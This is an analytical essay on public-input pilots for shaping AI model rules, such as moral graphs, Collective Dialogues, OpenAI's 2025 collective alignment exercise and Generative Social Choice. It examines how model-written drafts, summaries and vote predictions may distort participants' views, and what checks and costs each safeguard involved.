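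Participant approval is a much weaker safeguard against changes that the participant doesn't notice. One participant's card includes feelings of "loyalty and blessing", words she never used, and omits her remark about how others would feel. She didn't mention either change. Her approval also can't show whether seven rounds of sympathetic questions had shifted her view.

The chatbot had dropped her original answer, "Don't do it", before it asked her to approve anything. Klingefjord and colleagues regard this as a success. They argue that a campaign can easily spread a slogan, but a list rooted in someone's own past choices is harder to fake, which makes the result more robust to political manipulation. That is a reasonable argument against slogans. But the Meaning Alignment Institute concedes in a footnote that some rules are not based on a deeper value, and that the chatbot then tends to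 find something else that matters to the person. When someone's considered view is a rule, the chatbot writes a different answer and asks them to approve that instead.

A participant might also have seen a card from somebody else's interview, because GPT-4 checked each new card against the existing ones and showed the existing card if it found a match. About 97 per cent of the 500 participants got as far as a card, and the final collection held 85. If those were all the distinct cards, and each began with one person, around 400 people were represented by a card that GPT-4 had first written for another participant. Klingefjord and colleagues asked people about these matches afterwards, and 95 per cent felt well represented, although it is easier to agree with a pleasant, well-written card than to say what is missing from it. Asking them was still a useful check on merging, and Anthropic's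 participants were never asked.

### From cards to a moral graph

The team then asked participants which cards were wiser than others and combined the answers into a "moral graph". An arrow from one card to another means that participants broadly agreed the second was wiser in a particular context, such as advising someone in distress.

GPT-4 grouped cards that might be better or worse versions of each other and wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one card to the next. Each participant read three stories and judged whether the person had become wiser. The team kept the arrow between two cards if most people agreed with it and few thought it should point the other way. It then ranked the cards with PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, which passes part of each card's score along its arrows.

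An invented example shows how PageRank can change the winner. Forty people agree that card B is wiser than card A, and ten others agree that card C is wiser than B. B wins a simple vote count by 40 to 10. Under PageRank with its usual setting, each card passes on 85 per cent of its score. If A scores 1, B scores 1 + 0.85 = 1.85 and C scores 1 + 0.85 × 1.85 = 2.57, so C wins. Once the arrows from A to B and from B to C exist, the number of votes doesn't affect these scores.

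Klingefjord and colleagues want this because it lets a good answer rise even if few people thought of it. They cite "Informed Autonomy", the most common card among participants who mentioned having had or considered an abortion. As more votes came in, the card rose in the PageRank table but slipped slightly on direct votes. This is one card on one question, so it illustrates the claim more than it tests it.

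The method also gives GPT-4 a lot of influence. A card can only receive an arrow if GPT-4 has written a story that ends with it, and a card at the end of a chain has a large advantage. The team also designed the prompts to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so the stories weren't neutral. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the method is susceptible to model bias and that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. In the institute's first report, only two of 71 candidate arrows failed because participants disagreed about the direction. That could mean people share a sense of what is wise, or that GPT-4 writes persuasive stories. Showing half the participants each story in reverse would help to separate these explanations. If people approved of the move in both directions, their agreement would be very weak evidence of a shared sense of what is wise.

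The religious participant's card ended up in a branch of the graph where the winner was "Faith-anchored personal growth". Under that winning card, ChatGPT should consider the user's personal relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience. The participant's original answer, "Don't do it", had contributed to an instruction under which ChatGPT might help the girl decide either way.

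About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought their card had ended up in a fair position. An appendix to the paper cites the second figure as the share of people with a losing card who endorsed the winning card ahead of their own. That is a different question, because people can accept that they lost fairly without thinking the winner was right. The team also ran two Polis votes with 300 people each, and the interview process got higher ratings on every relevant question. Few of the pilots have a comparison like this, but it compares two whole procedures and measures satisfaction, on which a flattering interviewer would also score well.

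Participants chose cards written for other questions about as often as cards written for their own (38.3 and 38.2 per cent of the times they saw them). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalise to new situations. One would also expect this result if a single model had written all the cards in the same agreeable style, or because the software picked cards that resembled the participant's own.

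The median participant took 15 minutes, and each interview used about 35,000 tokens (the units of text that language models process). For 500 people, that is roughly 125 hours of participants' time and 17.5 million tokens. The institute estimated that a global run with 100 questions instead of three would cost $50,000 for participants and computing alone. Participants judged the graph before any model had learned from it, and the institute expected satisfaction to fall once a graph had real consequences. Klingefjord later appealed in *Wise AI* for money to fine-tune an open model and raised $5,550.

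The team published the graph, the data and the code, so a reader can trace each winning card back to what participants wrote. This may be the most valuable safeguard for a process with so much model-written text. Readers can see the problem with the religious participant's card only because her transcript is public.

### Checking a model's summary by hand

Recursive Public handled the model's influence differently, by having people do the same job alongside it. Chatham House, a British think tank, ran the project with the AI Objectives Institute and vTaiwan, a Taiwanese community that organises online consultations. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports three groups of participants: 528 people from around the world, 327 young people and 212 people in Taiwan. The team used Polis, wrote seed statements to cover a range of views, and logged every moderation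 decision.

A tool called Talk to the City, which uses GPT-4 and Claude, then extracted arguments from the statements, grouped similar ones and named the groups. The analysts rewrote vague names. For example, the tool had proposed nearly identical names for two groups about the environment, which the analysts changed to "Conservationism", for worries about AI's own footprint, and "Techno-environmentalism", for hopes that AI could help. Devine and colleagues admit that other analysts might have drawn different conclusions, so renaming the groups replaced some of the model's choices with the analysts' own.

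The team also gave Claude the results of the young people's vote on whether AI should answer differently in different cultures. Devine and colleagues found "strong alignment" between Claude's summary and the one their analysts had written. But the figures in Claude's summary, which they reprint, can't all be right.

| Item in Claude's summary | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Theme: AI should follow universal principles (25 statements) | 281 | 86 |
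| Theme: AI should adapt to local context (17 statements) | 255 | 104 |
| Theme: AI should be carefully regulated (12 statements) | 186 | 13 |
| Single statement: follow a country's laws even if it does not respect human rights | 74 | 195 |
| Single statement: reflect religious traditions in very religious countries | 144 | 106 |
| Single statement: give different answers on women's rights in different countries | 55 | 207 |

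Each of the three statements drew more disagreement than the total given for any theme, although a theme's total should be at least as large as the count for any statement in it. All three statements favour adapting to local context, and together they got 273 votes for and 508 against, or 35 per cent support. Claude's total for that theme implies 71 per cent, so the summary made local adaptation look about twice as popular as it was on the three statements quoted in the summary.

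The usefulness of a human check depends on what people compare. The analysts had concluded that participants were split, and Claude's summary described mixed opinions, so the two appeared to match. Adding up the votes in a spreadsheet would have exposed the error without requiring any judgement.

This kind of error would be more serious in the system that Devine and colleagues hope to build. It would use what they call "recursion", in which the output of one discussion becomes the input of the next, eventually with language models passing the summaries along automatically. The next group would then start from the belief that most young people favour local adaptation. Devine and colleagues recommend returning summaries to participants so they can check them for accuracy, which would help, though participants rarely know the totals either.

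The pilot had no recruitment budget and relied on newsletters, social media and personal contacts, which produced a skewed sample. In the international group, 52 per cent lived in the UK, 52 per cent worked in or around AI and about 65 per cent were men. Devine and colleagues defend this as a "voices in the room" approach, which aims to include the groups with a stake in a question rather than mirror a population. It is an awkward choice for limiting circularity, because people who work in AI are closer than most to the developers whose influence is at issue.

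### Letting experts set the limits

Case Law for AI Policy, a team mostly from the University of Washington, set limits in advance on what the model could write. The team wanted to guide AI by precedents, as courts do. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial of the idea on legal advice. The team collected 33 example questions, many from a Reddit forum, and held six online workshops in August 2023 with 20 legal experts, in groups of three or four. The experts discussed which kinds of AI response were appropriate and which facts their answer depended on. For a mobile games company that sells user data, the relevant facts included whether children play the games and whether the advertisers also collect data.

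GPT-4 then produced new cases by varying one of these facts at a time. Feng and colleagues used it because writing the variations by hand would be slow, and they reasoned that the model would have little discretion, since the experts had already decided what should vary. Their own example suggests it had more. In the original case, the user asks in general terms what the company's legal strategy should include. GPT-4 wrote three variations on whether advertisers collect data, and in all three it also changed the user's question to ask specifically about privacy law, advertising rules and user consent. A user who already knows which laws to worry about may need a different answer from one who doesn't.

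Feng and colleagues propose that members of the public next rate five possible responses to each case and correct the cases as well. This should catch nonsense, but someone who hasn't seen the original question could not tell that GPT-4 had narrowed it. The five types of response offer a real choice, from a content warning to a detailed answer with facts, but the team took them from styles it had observed in OpenAI's own models.

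*Alignment as Jurisprudence*, whose author has since begun working with the team, argues that the main benefit of the approach is its detail. A worked case leaves a model less to interpret than a principle such as "be respectful". This addresses a weakness of Anthropic's public constitution, but it relies on 20 legal experts to decide what counts as relevant.

### Votes, moderators and transcripts

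Aligned, a platform built by the company Energize.AI, was closer to Anthropic's approach. Shaotran, Pesok and colleagues (2023) report in *Aligned* that 680 participants produced a constitution of 30 guidelines with 93 per cent overall support. OpenAI's public list of the projects (2023) describes the selection method as a "community notes" algorithm, after Twitter's system, which relies on a kind of bridging score. The 93 per cent figure is less informative than it looks, because a method that keeps only widely supported guidelines almost guarantees wide support. Asking a fresh sample of people to judge the finished list would give a better estimate of support.

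Inclusive.AI experimented with the voting rule, giving people tokens to spread over several statements. This can change the winner. Suppose everyone has ten tokens, 30 people put all ten on one proposal, and 70 people put three each on its rival. The minority's proposal wins by 300 tokens to 210. OpenAI reports that people found voting methods more democratic and fair if the methods reflected strength of feeling and gave everyone an equal say. *Aligning AI with Public Values* (2024), a later study on the same platform, set up separate voting spaces for different rules and recorded the votes on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter. Comparing rules is a good way to see how much a scoring rule affects the result. The ledger protects the count, but it can't protect participants from being influenced by the conversations they had before voting, first with an AI and then with each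 other.

Rappler, a news organisation in the Philippines, held over a dozen consultations between September and November 2023, using both human and AI moderators. For the AI sessions, it prompted ChatGPT to lead chat-room discussions as "Rai". Rappler reported that participants found the human-moderated sessions more engaging, meaningful and trustworthy. The consultations produced at least 95 initial policy ideas, but the language models did poorly at turning ideas into enforceable policies, and the team concluded that it needed human experts for that.

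People trusted the sessions with human moderators more, but they could not see the errors introduced when Rappler transcribed those sessions with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system. Some of the errors in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon significantly changed the meaning of what participants had said. Human moderators could not prevent this because transcription happened afterwards. The distortion was also uneven, affecting people who were not speaking English. The process was circular because OpenAI had asked for the public's views and its own software then altered some of them, although there is no reason to think the errors favoured OpenAI. Having a speaker of each language check the transcripts would catch most of the errors, but it would take many hours of listening.

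Deliberation at Scale put participants in small video calls with an AI facilitator, so people mainly heard arguments from one another. One member of the team told Innovation Origins, in *What did OpenAI think of it?*, that talking on its platform "promotes opinion-building", and quoted an email in which OpenAI called itself "so impressed" by the work. Neither remark is evidence of whether the facilitator was neutral, which matters more if the calls do build opinions, as the team hopes.

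Ubuntu-AI addressed the developer's control over what a model learns from. Its platform paid African artists and designers to contribute information about their own work. The payment gives contributors a reason to describe their work themselves instead of leaving a developer to collect descriptions from elsewhere, but it doesn't check how a model later uses those descriptions.

### What the case reports can establish

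One documented failure is enough to show that a failure is possible. A case report can show, without a control group, that Whisper mistranscribed some Tagalog or that GPT-4 persuaded a participant to set aside her objection. Case reports are also good evidence that a process is practical, for example that 500 people can finish a chatbot interview in about 15 minutes and that most of them enjoy it.

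The case reports are poor evidence that a safeguard worked. To know whether reviewing value cards reduced GPT-4's influence, one would want to compare cards that participants had reviewed with cards they hadn't, or GPT-4's cards with another model's. The reports are also poor evidence that taking part changed people's opinions. OpenAI reports that participation in two of the projects made people more likely to think the public could help guide AI, but also that many teams saw opinions change from day to day. If opinions move that much on their own, a before-and-after difference could easily be drift, or politeness towards the organisers.

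Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists viewed AI behaviour more favourably in general. None of the safeguards in these pilots could correct for this bias, because it arose during recruitment, before participants had said anything. Even so, some participants were nervous about AI being used to write policy, and wanted to know when and how a process used it. Participants in Deliberation at Scale and Recursive Public were interested in AI's potential to improve democracy but cautious about how much power to give the systems and their developers. Given the recruitment bias, the wider public is probably more uneasy than these responses suggest.

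### OpenAI's own exercise in 2025

In January 2024 OpenAI announced a "Collective Alignment" team of researchers and engineers to collect public input on model behaviour and build it into its systems. That April, OpenAI (2024) described the team's work as developing processes and platforms for democratic input. By the time OpenAI published *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), an update to its public document on how its models should behave, it was running pilot studies with around 1,000 people.

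OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports the results of an exercise of about that size. The participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English, though they could write in their own language, and none had to read the Model Spec. They saw artificial prompts on contested subjects, each with four possible responses. Three were meant to cover different realistic opinions, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. Participants ranked the four, explained their ranking, scored ready-made criteria and wrote their own. Each did this for between 5 and 20 prompts, which is more work than voting on Polis.

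To compare the public's view with the Model Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Spec. People agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about the limits of speech, such as political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure sounds like public endorsement of the Spec, but it has an obvious weakness. OpenAI points out that the ranker had earlier learned from data on human preferences, which probably affected how it read the Spec. A model that ignored the Spec entirely and guessed what people like would also agree with people fairly often. The natural control is to run the ranker again without the Spec, or with a deliberately bad one, and see how far agreement falls. If it stayed near 80 per cent, the result would say almost nothing about the Spec. (If agreement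 means agreeing on which of two responses is better, pure guessing would already score 50.)

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes to the Spec and kept those that made the ranker agree more with the participants. In the other version, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a reasoning model judged whether participants' explanations supported them. Running both was a useful safeguard because each could expose what the other missed. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to respond to an indirect hint of suicidal intent, which the automated version overlooked. But a model judged the proposals in both versions, and OpenAI warns that the automated results can change with the underlying model.

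Participants never saw the proposals. OpenAI acknowledges that its interpretation may therefore not match what they meant, and that checking would require asking them. On this point the exercise was weaker than Democratic Fine-Tuning, which OpenAI had funded two years earlier, because even a flawed approval step gives participants a chance to object. A thousand people had already been recruited, so a short follow-up survey would have cost little compared with the rest of the work.

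OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decision. They adopted some proposals, deferred others, and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. The adopted proposals included clearer wording for principles people already agreed with. OpenAI was less willing to make changes higher up in the Spec's hierarchy of instructions, and least willing to change its platform-wide rules, so the public had the least influence over the firmest rules. OpenAI had reasons to be cautious, because participants had ranked responses to specific prompts without weighing, for example, the risk of mass political persuasion or what permitting erotica might mean for children's safety. These are good reasons not to treat the rankings as a vote, but also to give participants the missing information and ask again, as a deliberative poll does.

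OpenAI released the dataset, so outsiders can test other rankers and other ways of drawing rules from the responses. It also said that the adopted changes would appear in the next release of the Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms OpenAI is investing in, alongside what it learns from deploying its models, so public input remains part of how OpenAI says it revises the Spec. But investing in a mechanism is a weaker commitment than having a rule that can be traced to what people asked for, and OpenAI has not promised to be bound by the answers.

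## Collective Dialogues: rules drafted by GPT-4 and voted on by the public

One of the teams OpenAI funded in 2023 showed participants the rules it had drawn from their answers and held a vote on them. OpenAI never showed participants the rules it drew from their answers in its own 2025 exercise. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes the team's process, in which GPT-4 drafts a policy, experts and members of the public revise it, and about 1,000 new people vote on the result. The team ran it three times with the US public, on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, wars and conflicts, and vaccine information. They published the recruitment cost of each run, which allows a rough estimate of what the main safeguards cost.

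### Five steps

The process uses Remesh, a platform for "collective dialogues". A moderator asks a few hundred people open-ended questions, and they answer in writing and then vote on one another's answers. Konya, who built the project's AI tools, works for the company behind the platform.

| Step | What people did | What AI did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public input | 250 to 300 recruits learned about the issue, answered questions and voted on answers | A model predicted the votes they didn't cast |
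| 2. First draft | Facilitators kept 7 to 15 clauses | GPT-4 wrote 30 to 40 clauses and scored the evidence for each |
| 3. Expert revision | Experts suggested changes and facilitators edited the text | Automated tools sometimes looked for edge cases |
| 4. Public revision | 250 to 300 new recruits commented and facilitators edited again | Remesh's tools can group and summarise comments |
| 5. Final vote | About 1,000 new recruits voted on each clause and on the whole policy | GPT-4 compared the policy with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights |

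The facilitators, the team running the process, were involved in every step. They wrote the material participants learned from and found the experts through their own contacts. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that biased or ignorant facilitators could damage the process.

The experts could add rules as well as tidy them. Doctors who read the first medical draft objected that it referred to "trusted sources" without defining them. The facilitators then added a clause ranking the sources, with medical societies' guidelines at the top and individual doctors' opinions at the bottom.

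### Choosing the answers GPT-4 works from

The team ranked participants' answers by max-min bridging agreement, which is the lowest level of agreement that an answer receives in any group. If *a*ᵢⱼ is the share of group *j* that agrees with answer *i*, then across groups 1 to *N*:

*b*ᵢ = min(*a*ᵢ₁, *a*ᵢ₂, …, *a*ᵢₙ)

The groups were based on demographics such as age, religion and political party. In Collective Dialogues, strong support in one group can't make up for weaker support in another, whereas it partly can under the group-aware consensus score that Anthropic's team used.

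In a screenshot from the vaccine run, two answers each had 55 per cent agreement overall. One said the AI should give people all the available information and refer them to the CDC, the US public health agency. The other said it should "steer clear of the topic". Among the seven groups visible in the screenshot, the first answer's lowest score was 46 per cent, from the youngest people, and the second's was 51 per cent, from women. Judged by the lowest score among these groups, the second answer ranks higher.

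Revel and Pénigaud describe a more extreme case. Suppose 100 Republicans agree on everything, 100 Democrats agree on everything, and the parties have nothing in common, except that one member of each supports one other statement. That statement scores 0.01 and everything else scores zero, so an idea with two supporters out of 200 ranks first. Requiring a minimum level of support would exclude it.

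Most of the percentages behind these rankings are also partly predictions. Each run collected around 5,000 written answers and nearly 100,000 votes, or about 20 votes per answer. The youngest group made up 30 per cent of the vaccine dialogue, so its members would have cast about six votes per answer on average. A model estimated the remaining votes. Konya, Qiu and colleagues describe a model of this kind in *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment*. It combines a language model with statistical patterns in how people vote. Revel and Pénigaud give its reported accuracy as 75 to 80 per cent.

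If 90 per cent of a group agree with an answer, and the model predicts both agree and disagree votes with 80 per cent accuracy, it will predict 74 per cent agreement. Errors like this shrink the gaps between answers but don't change their order. Errors concentrated in one group are worse. Because the group with the lowest agreement sets an answer's score, one bad estimate can give a low score to an answer that nearly everyone likes. A language model was therefore already influencing the policy before GPT-4 drafted anything.

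### Tying each clause to a participant's words

GPT-4 summarised the highest-ranked answers, then wrote clauses from the summary, the answers and two example clauses that the team supplied. For each clause, an automated search found the participant answer that best supported it, and GPT-4 rated how strongly that answer implied the clause, from 0 to 1. The clause's justification score is this "entailment" rating multiplied by the answer's bridging agreement.

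In the paper's example, GPT-4 wrote a clause telling the AI to link to reputable medical sources and peer-reviewed studies. The supporting answer had an entailment rating of 0.8 and bridging agreement of 0.6, so the clause scored 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

This limits GPT-4's ability to add rules that participants' answers don't support. If it had invented a rule that the closest answer implied at only 0.1, the same bridging agreement would have given the rule a score of 0.06, near the bottom of the list. Facilitators also saw the supporting answer next to each clause, so they could compare the two without rereading thousands of answers. The check required nothing more from participants because it reused their existing answers.

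But the example also shows how loose the check can be. The participant's answer covered only users who clearly intended to make a health decision, and it told the AI to stress the importance of consulting a professional. GPT-4's clause applied to everyone, left out the advice to consult a professional, and added links and peer-reviewed studies that the answer hadn't mentioned. A stricter reader might have rated the entailment at 0.4, halving the score to 0.24. GPT-4 was rating clauses it had written itself, and having a few people rate a sample of them would have shown how generous its ratings were.

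The team's two example clauses may also have influenced the final policies. One was about providing "accurate, well-sourced" information, and all three policies include an instruction to favour reliable sources. Participants had asked for that too, so the example may have made very little difference. Konya and colleagues published their code and data, so outsiders could test this by rerunning the drafting with different examples or a different model.

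### What each safeguard cost

The headcounts and recruitment costs below are published figures. The other columns are derived, the last two on the assumption that cost follows headcount.

| Policy | People recruited | Recruitment cost | Cost per person | Final vote | Public revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 1,500 | $12,000 | $8.00 | $8,000 | $2,000 |
| Wars and conflicts | 1,600 | $9,651 | $6.03 | About $6,000 | About $1,800 |
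| Vaccines | 1,600 | $9,544 | $5.97 | About $6,000 | About $1,800 |

Each run took around two weeks. Participants earned $12 to $15 an hour, so $6 to $8 would pay for 24 to 40 minutes of a person's time, or less if the recruitment platform took a fee. The final vote may have taken less time than the earlier dialogues, which asked people to write more. If so, the estimates for the vote are too high. About 90 per cent of recruits finished, so each completed response cost about a ninth more than each recruit.

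Recruitment for the three runs cost $31,195, or about $10,400 per run. The total is less than a third of the team's $100,000 grant. The published costs cover only recruitment, not staff, experts' time, the Remesh software or the use of GPT-4, so a city council would need to budget more than $10,400 for a similar run.

The vote took up about two-thirds of the recruitment money, mainly because the team wanted separate results for demographic groups. A random sample of 250 would cost a quarter as much as a sample of 1,000, and its margin of error on overall support would be about 5 or 6 percentage points instead of about 3. But the team defined its groups so that each had at least 100 voters, and the margin for the smallest groups is still about 9 points. With 250 voters, some of those groups would have had only about 25 people.

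### What the final vote measured

Support was 75 per cent for the medical policy, 81 per cent for the policy on wars and conflicts, and 78 per cent for the vaccine policy. The lowest support in any demographic group was 70, 75 and 72 per cent. Even the vaccine policy had support from 72 per cent of Republicans and 87 per cent of Democrats.

The voters were a fresh sample. They voted on each clause directly, so the result didn't depend on predicted votes. Before voting, they read a "citizens' statement", a selection of the arguments for and against the policy that participants in the revision round had most agreed with. This helped counter any one-sidedness in the policy's wording.

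The clause-by-clause results showed the experts' influence. The doctors' ranking of sources got 64 per cent support, the second-lowest of the medical policy's eleven clauses. The clause stayed in because the vote came last and the process had no rule for removing unpopular clauses. In a later project, the team kept only items with more than 75 per cent support overall and more than 66 per cent in every group. Only four of the eleven medical clauses would have passed the 75 per cent threshold.

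The sample also made the policies look more popular than they probably were. In the medical vote, 31 per cent of participants were more excited than concerned about AI and 26 per cent were more concerned than excited. In a 2023 Pew survey of Americans, the figures were 10 and 52 per cent. Support for the policy was 87 per cent among the excited and 54 per cent among the concerned. Reweighting the sample to match Pew's figures lowers overall support from 75 to about 66 per cent. Konya and colleagues acknowledge the problem and estimate that true support could be up to 10 points lower.

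The claim that support never fell below 70 per cent in any group holds only for the groups the team chose to count. On the same numbers, the bridging figure for the medical policy would have been 54 per cent if the team had also grouped people by their attitude to AI. This omission is important because, on a policy about AI, that attitude may divide people more than age or religion does.

Voting on the clauses seems to have changed opinions as well. Before and after people judged the clauses, Konya and colleagues asked them whether they supported the policy. Support rose every time, which the team takes as basic evidence of deliberation. People may have understood the policy better, but someone who has just approved nine of eleven clauses may also feel obliged to approve the whole.

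### Rules that nobody drafted

A yes-or-no vote can show that people dislike a rule, but not that they would have preferred one that isn't on the ballot. In this pilot, the facilitators rejected at least half of GPT-4's clauses before the vote, and other possible clauses were never written.

All three policies say they should be updated regularly as AI's capabilities evolve. According to OpenAI, the idea came up in deliberations with different groups of participants, and support for it averaged 85 per cent. The rule is sensible, but it also suits a developer that wants to change the policy later, because it doesn't say who must approve the changes. A clause requiring the public's approval might have been just as popular, but nobody voted on one.

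The most worrying part of having GPT-4 draft rules for assistants like itself is that a biased model could write popular, unobjectionable rules and leave out the inconvenient ones. The pilot offers no evidence that the model favoured OpenAI. To look for such omissions, the team could have asked people to draft a second policy from the same answers and compared the two. An easier check on the facilitators would have been to add a few clauses they had rejected to the final vote.

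The public revision round does more than the vote to address omissions and costs less than a third as much. Participants could say what worried them about the policy and what would improve it, although the facilitators decided which comments to act on. An organiser who could afford only one would have to choose between learning what the policy is missing and learning how many people approve of it.

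Max-min agreement can also fail to protect people who don't belong to a recognised group. OpenAI reports that every session included a few people who felt strongly that it was always wrong to restrict how an assistant answers certain questions. They were outvoted, and a score based on age, religion and party gave them no more protection than majority voting did.

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that protects groups of any size without naming them in advance. A group with 30 per cent of the voters can block a statement if all of them prefer more than 70 per cent of the possible statements to it. The full definition adds a small tolerance, ε, to the 70 per cent. The opponents of restrictions would count as a group under this test but would have little power. If they made up 5 per cent of voters, they could block a statement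 only if they all agreed that more than 95 per cent of the possible statements were better.

The "possible statements" could be everything a language model might write in response to a given prompt. Chooi and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, at least one of ln(1/δ)/ε random drafts will pass the test. For ε = 0.1 and a probability of 95 per cent, that is 30 drafts. GPT-4 wrote about that many clauses in each run. However, the theorem applies to choosing one statement rather than a whole policy, and identifying which draft passes takes more drafts.

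Their guarantee, however, depends on which rules the model tends to write. If it almost never writes a certain kind of rule, that rule hardly counts as an alternative, and the people who want it can't use it to block anything. Chooi and colleagues say the range of statements must itself be broadly acceptable to voters. In their simulations, methods that had a language model write the common-ground statement did significantly worse when the model was poorly matched to the population.

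GPT-4 found no conflicts between the three policies and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but it had also drafted the first versions of those policies. Under the wars policy, assistants should avoid information from social media, opinion sites and politically affiliated sources. A lawyer could at least argue that this conflicts with Article 19, which protects the right to receive information through any media. The clause may well be justified, but a useful checker should flag it for discussion. Adding a clause that plainly violated a right would have shown whether GPT-4 could detect a conflict at all.

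Revel and Pénigaud argue that methods like this should help people understand their own and others' views and should not make binding decisions. That seems right for these policies. Support of 75 per cent is a good reason for a developer to take a rule seriously, but it doesn't show that the public would have chosen that rule from a wider range of options.

### Did people trust it?

Across all the dialogues, 87 per cent of participants found the experience enjoyable or meaningful, 79 per cent believed their contributions would be used appropriately, and 75 per cent trusted the process to produce a policy reflecting informed public consensus. The share who trusted the process was 69 per cent in the first dialogues, where people supplied ideas, and 82 per cent in the final ones, where they voted.

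OpenAI concluded that combining AI with non-AI steps, such as expert curation and a final vote, made the process efficient while the public still saw it as trustworthy and legitimate. The trust figures are weak evidence for this because every run included the non-AI steps, so there was no comparison. In one revision round, just before asking about trust, the team told participants that "we identified points of consensus and created an initial policy", and did not mention GPT-4. Unless participants had learned about the model earlier in the session, they would have assumed that people had written the draft. The team could easily have tested whether GPT-4's role affected trust by telling half of the participants about it.

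Anthis and colleagues compared three processes in a preregistered experiment with 746 people. Participants helped divide an AI safety budget by joining a discussion with AI agents, by having an agent speak for them, and by giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. Most preferred to take part themselves, and the single AI came last. Because an AI wrote the policy in all three versions, the experiment did not test whether people mind an AI doing the drafting.

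### Later uses

The team returned to the subject of health in *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024), which asked roughly 300 Americans what a chatbot should achieve in conversations about mental health. GPT-4 drafted objectives from their answers, seven mental health experts revised them, and a second group of about 300 people voted. This time the team explicitly intended the vote to catch changes that the model or the experts had introduced. It also added groups based on attitude to AI to its bridging measure, filling a gap in the 2023 medical result.

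Support rose to between 96 and 98 per cent. Konya and colleagues compare this with 76 per cent for a mental health policy made under the original method. The only matching figure in the 2023 results is for a single clause about mental health crises, so the figures may not be comparable. The new items were also easier to support, because almost everyone wants a distressed user to avoid impulsive actions, while people can disagree about what a chatbot should say to achieve that. The experts settled those details in 9 to 27 rules for each type of conversation, and the public didn't vote on them.

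A language model then judged whether responses followed the rules, as in Anthropic's training method. Unlike Anthropic's team, this one checked the model's judgements against experts' ratings. Across 65 responses, scores based on the model's judgements had a correlation of 0.84 with those ratings. The sample is small, but the check addresses the risk that a grader will apply the public's principles in its own way.

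Between April and July 2024, the method had a harder test with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) report in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground Between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders* that, with a GPT-4 model, drafting work that can take months took a few hours. Israelis and Palestinians jointly reviewed the questions, the draft statements and the results. To guard against bias from the AI or the experts, every participant could then vote on every statement, with no predicted votes. The final statements had at least 84 per cent agreement on each side.

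The team also added a second bridging measure, because max-min agreement could discard a good statement if the model wrongly predicted low support in one small group. Konya and colleagues point out that vague statements are easier to agree on than specific ones. Neither measure solved this problem, and a final vote can make it worse because it rewards a drafter for writing statements that nobody could object to.

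The Collective Intelligence Project, Anthropic's partner in 2023, has since used collective dialogues on a much larger scale. Its *Global Dialogues* program runs on Remesh in sessions of 15 to 60 minutes and lets partners, including AI companies, submit questions. According to *Democracy and AI*, the project's review of its work in 2025, six dialogues that year involved over 10,000 people in more than 70 countries, and Meta, Cohere and Taiwan's digital ministry were among those that used the findings.

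The review describes a loop in which public input shapes tests of AI models, the tests shape the models' behaviour, and the public then gives its views again. By then, many respondents will have been using those models. In the 2025 dialogues, 47 per cent said talking to chatbots made them more certain of their beliefs. For 2026 the organisation planned panels that would follow participants over time, which could help show whether people's opinions were moving towards the views in their chatbots' answers.

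## Generative Social Choice: a mathematical guarantee tested on new participants

Collective Dialogues relied on a vote by about 1,000 people to catch GPT-4's drafting errors. Another OpenAI grantee, a team based mostly at Harvard, wanted a reason to trust the draft before anyone voted on it. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) sets out the team's procedure for turning people's free-text opinions into a "slate", a short list of statements that each represent part of the group. The team proved that the slate is fair if a language model answers two kinds of question perfectly. They then measured how well a real model answers those questions, and asked 100 new people how well the slate represented them.

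Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, usually starts from a fixed list of options. In the 2016 Brexit referendum, for example, nobody could vote for a compromise. In "Generative Social Choice", the options are all the statements anyone could write. People can't vote on them all, so the procedure needs a model to suggest statements and predict how people would rate them.

The procedure can include statements that divide people, unlike the bridging scores used by Anthropic's team and Collective Dialogues. A slate can contain statements that contradict each other, as long as enough people support each one.

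### Two questions for the model

A discriminative query asks how much a given person would agree with a given statement. Disc(*i*, *α*) should return *u*ᵢ(*α*), the rating person *i* would give statement *α*. The person never sees the statement, so the model has to infer the rating from what they wrote in a survey.

A generative query prompts the model for the statement that a group would most support. Gen(*S*, *r*) should return, out of all possible statements, the one that maximizes the *r*-th highest rating in group *S*. If *r* is the size of the whole group, the model has to maximize the lowest rating, which tends to produce a bland statement that everyone can accept. If *r* is 1, only one person has to rate the statement highly.

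### What counts as fair

Suppose *k* statements have to represent *n* people, so that each statement stands for about *n*/*k* of them. A slate satisfies balanced justified representation (BJR) if there is some way of matching people to its statements in equal groups that leaves no coalition with a valid complaint. Write *ω*(*i*) for the statement matched to person *i*. A coalition *S* has a valid complaint if, for some possible statement *α* and some rating *θ*,

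|*S*| ≥ *n*/*k*, and for every *i* in *S*, *u*ᵢ(*α*) ≥ *θ* and *u*ᵢ(*ω*(*i*)) < *θ*.

The coalition is big enough to deserve its own statement, and there is a statement that all its members would rate at least *θ*, but each member has been matched to a statement they rate below *θ*.

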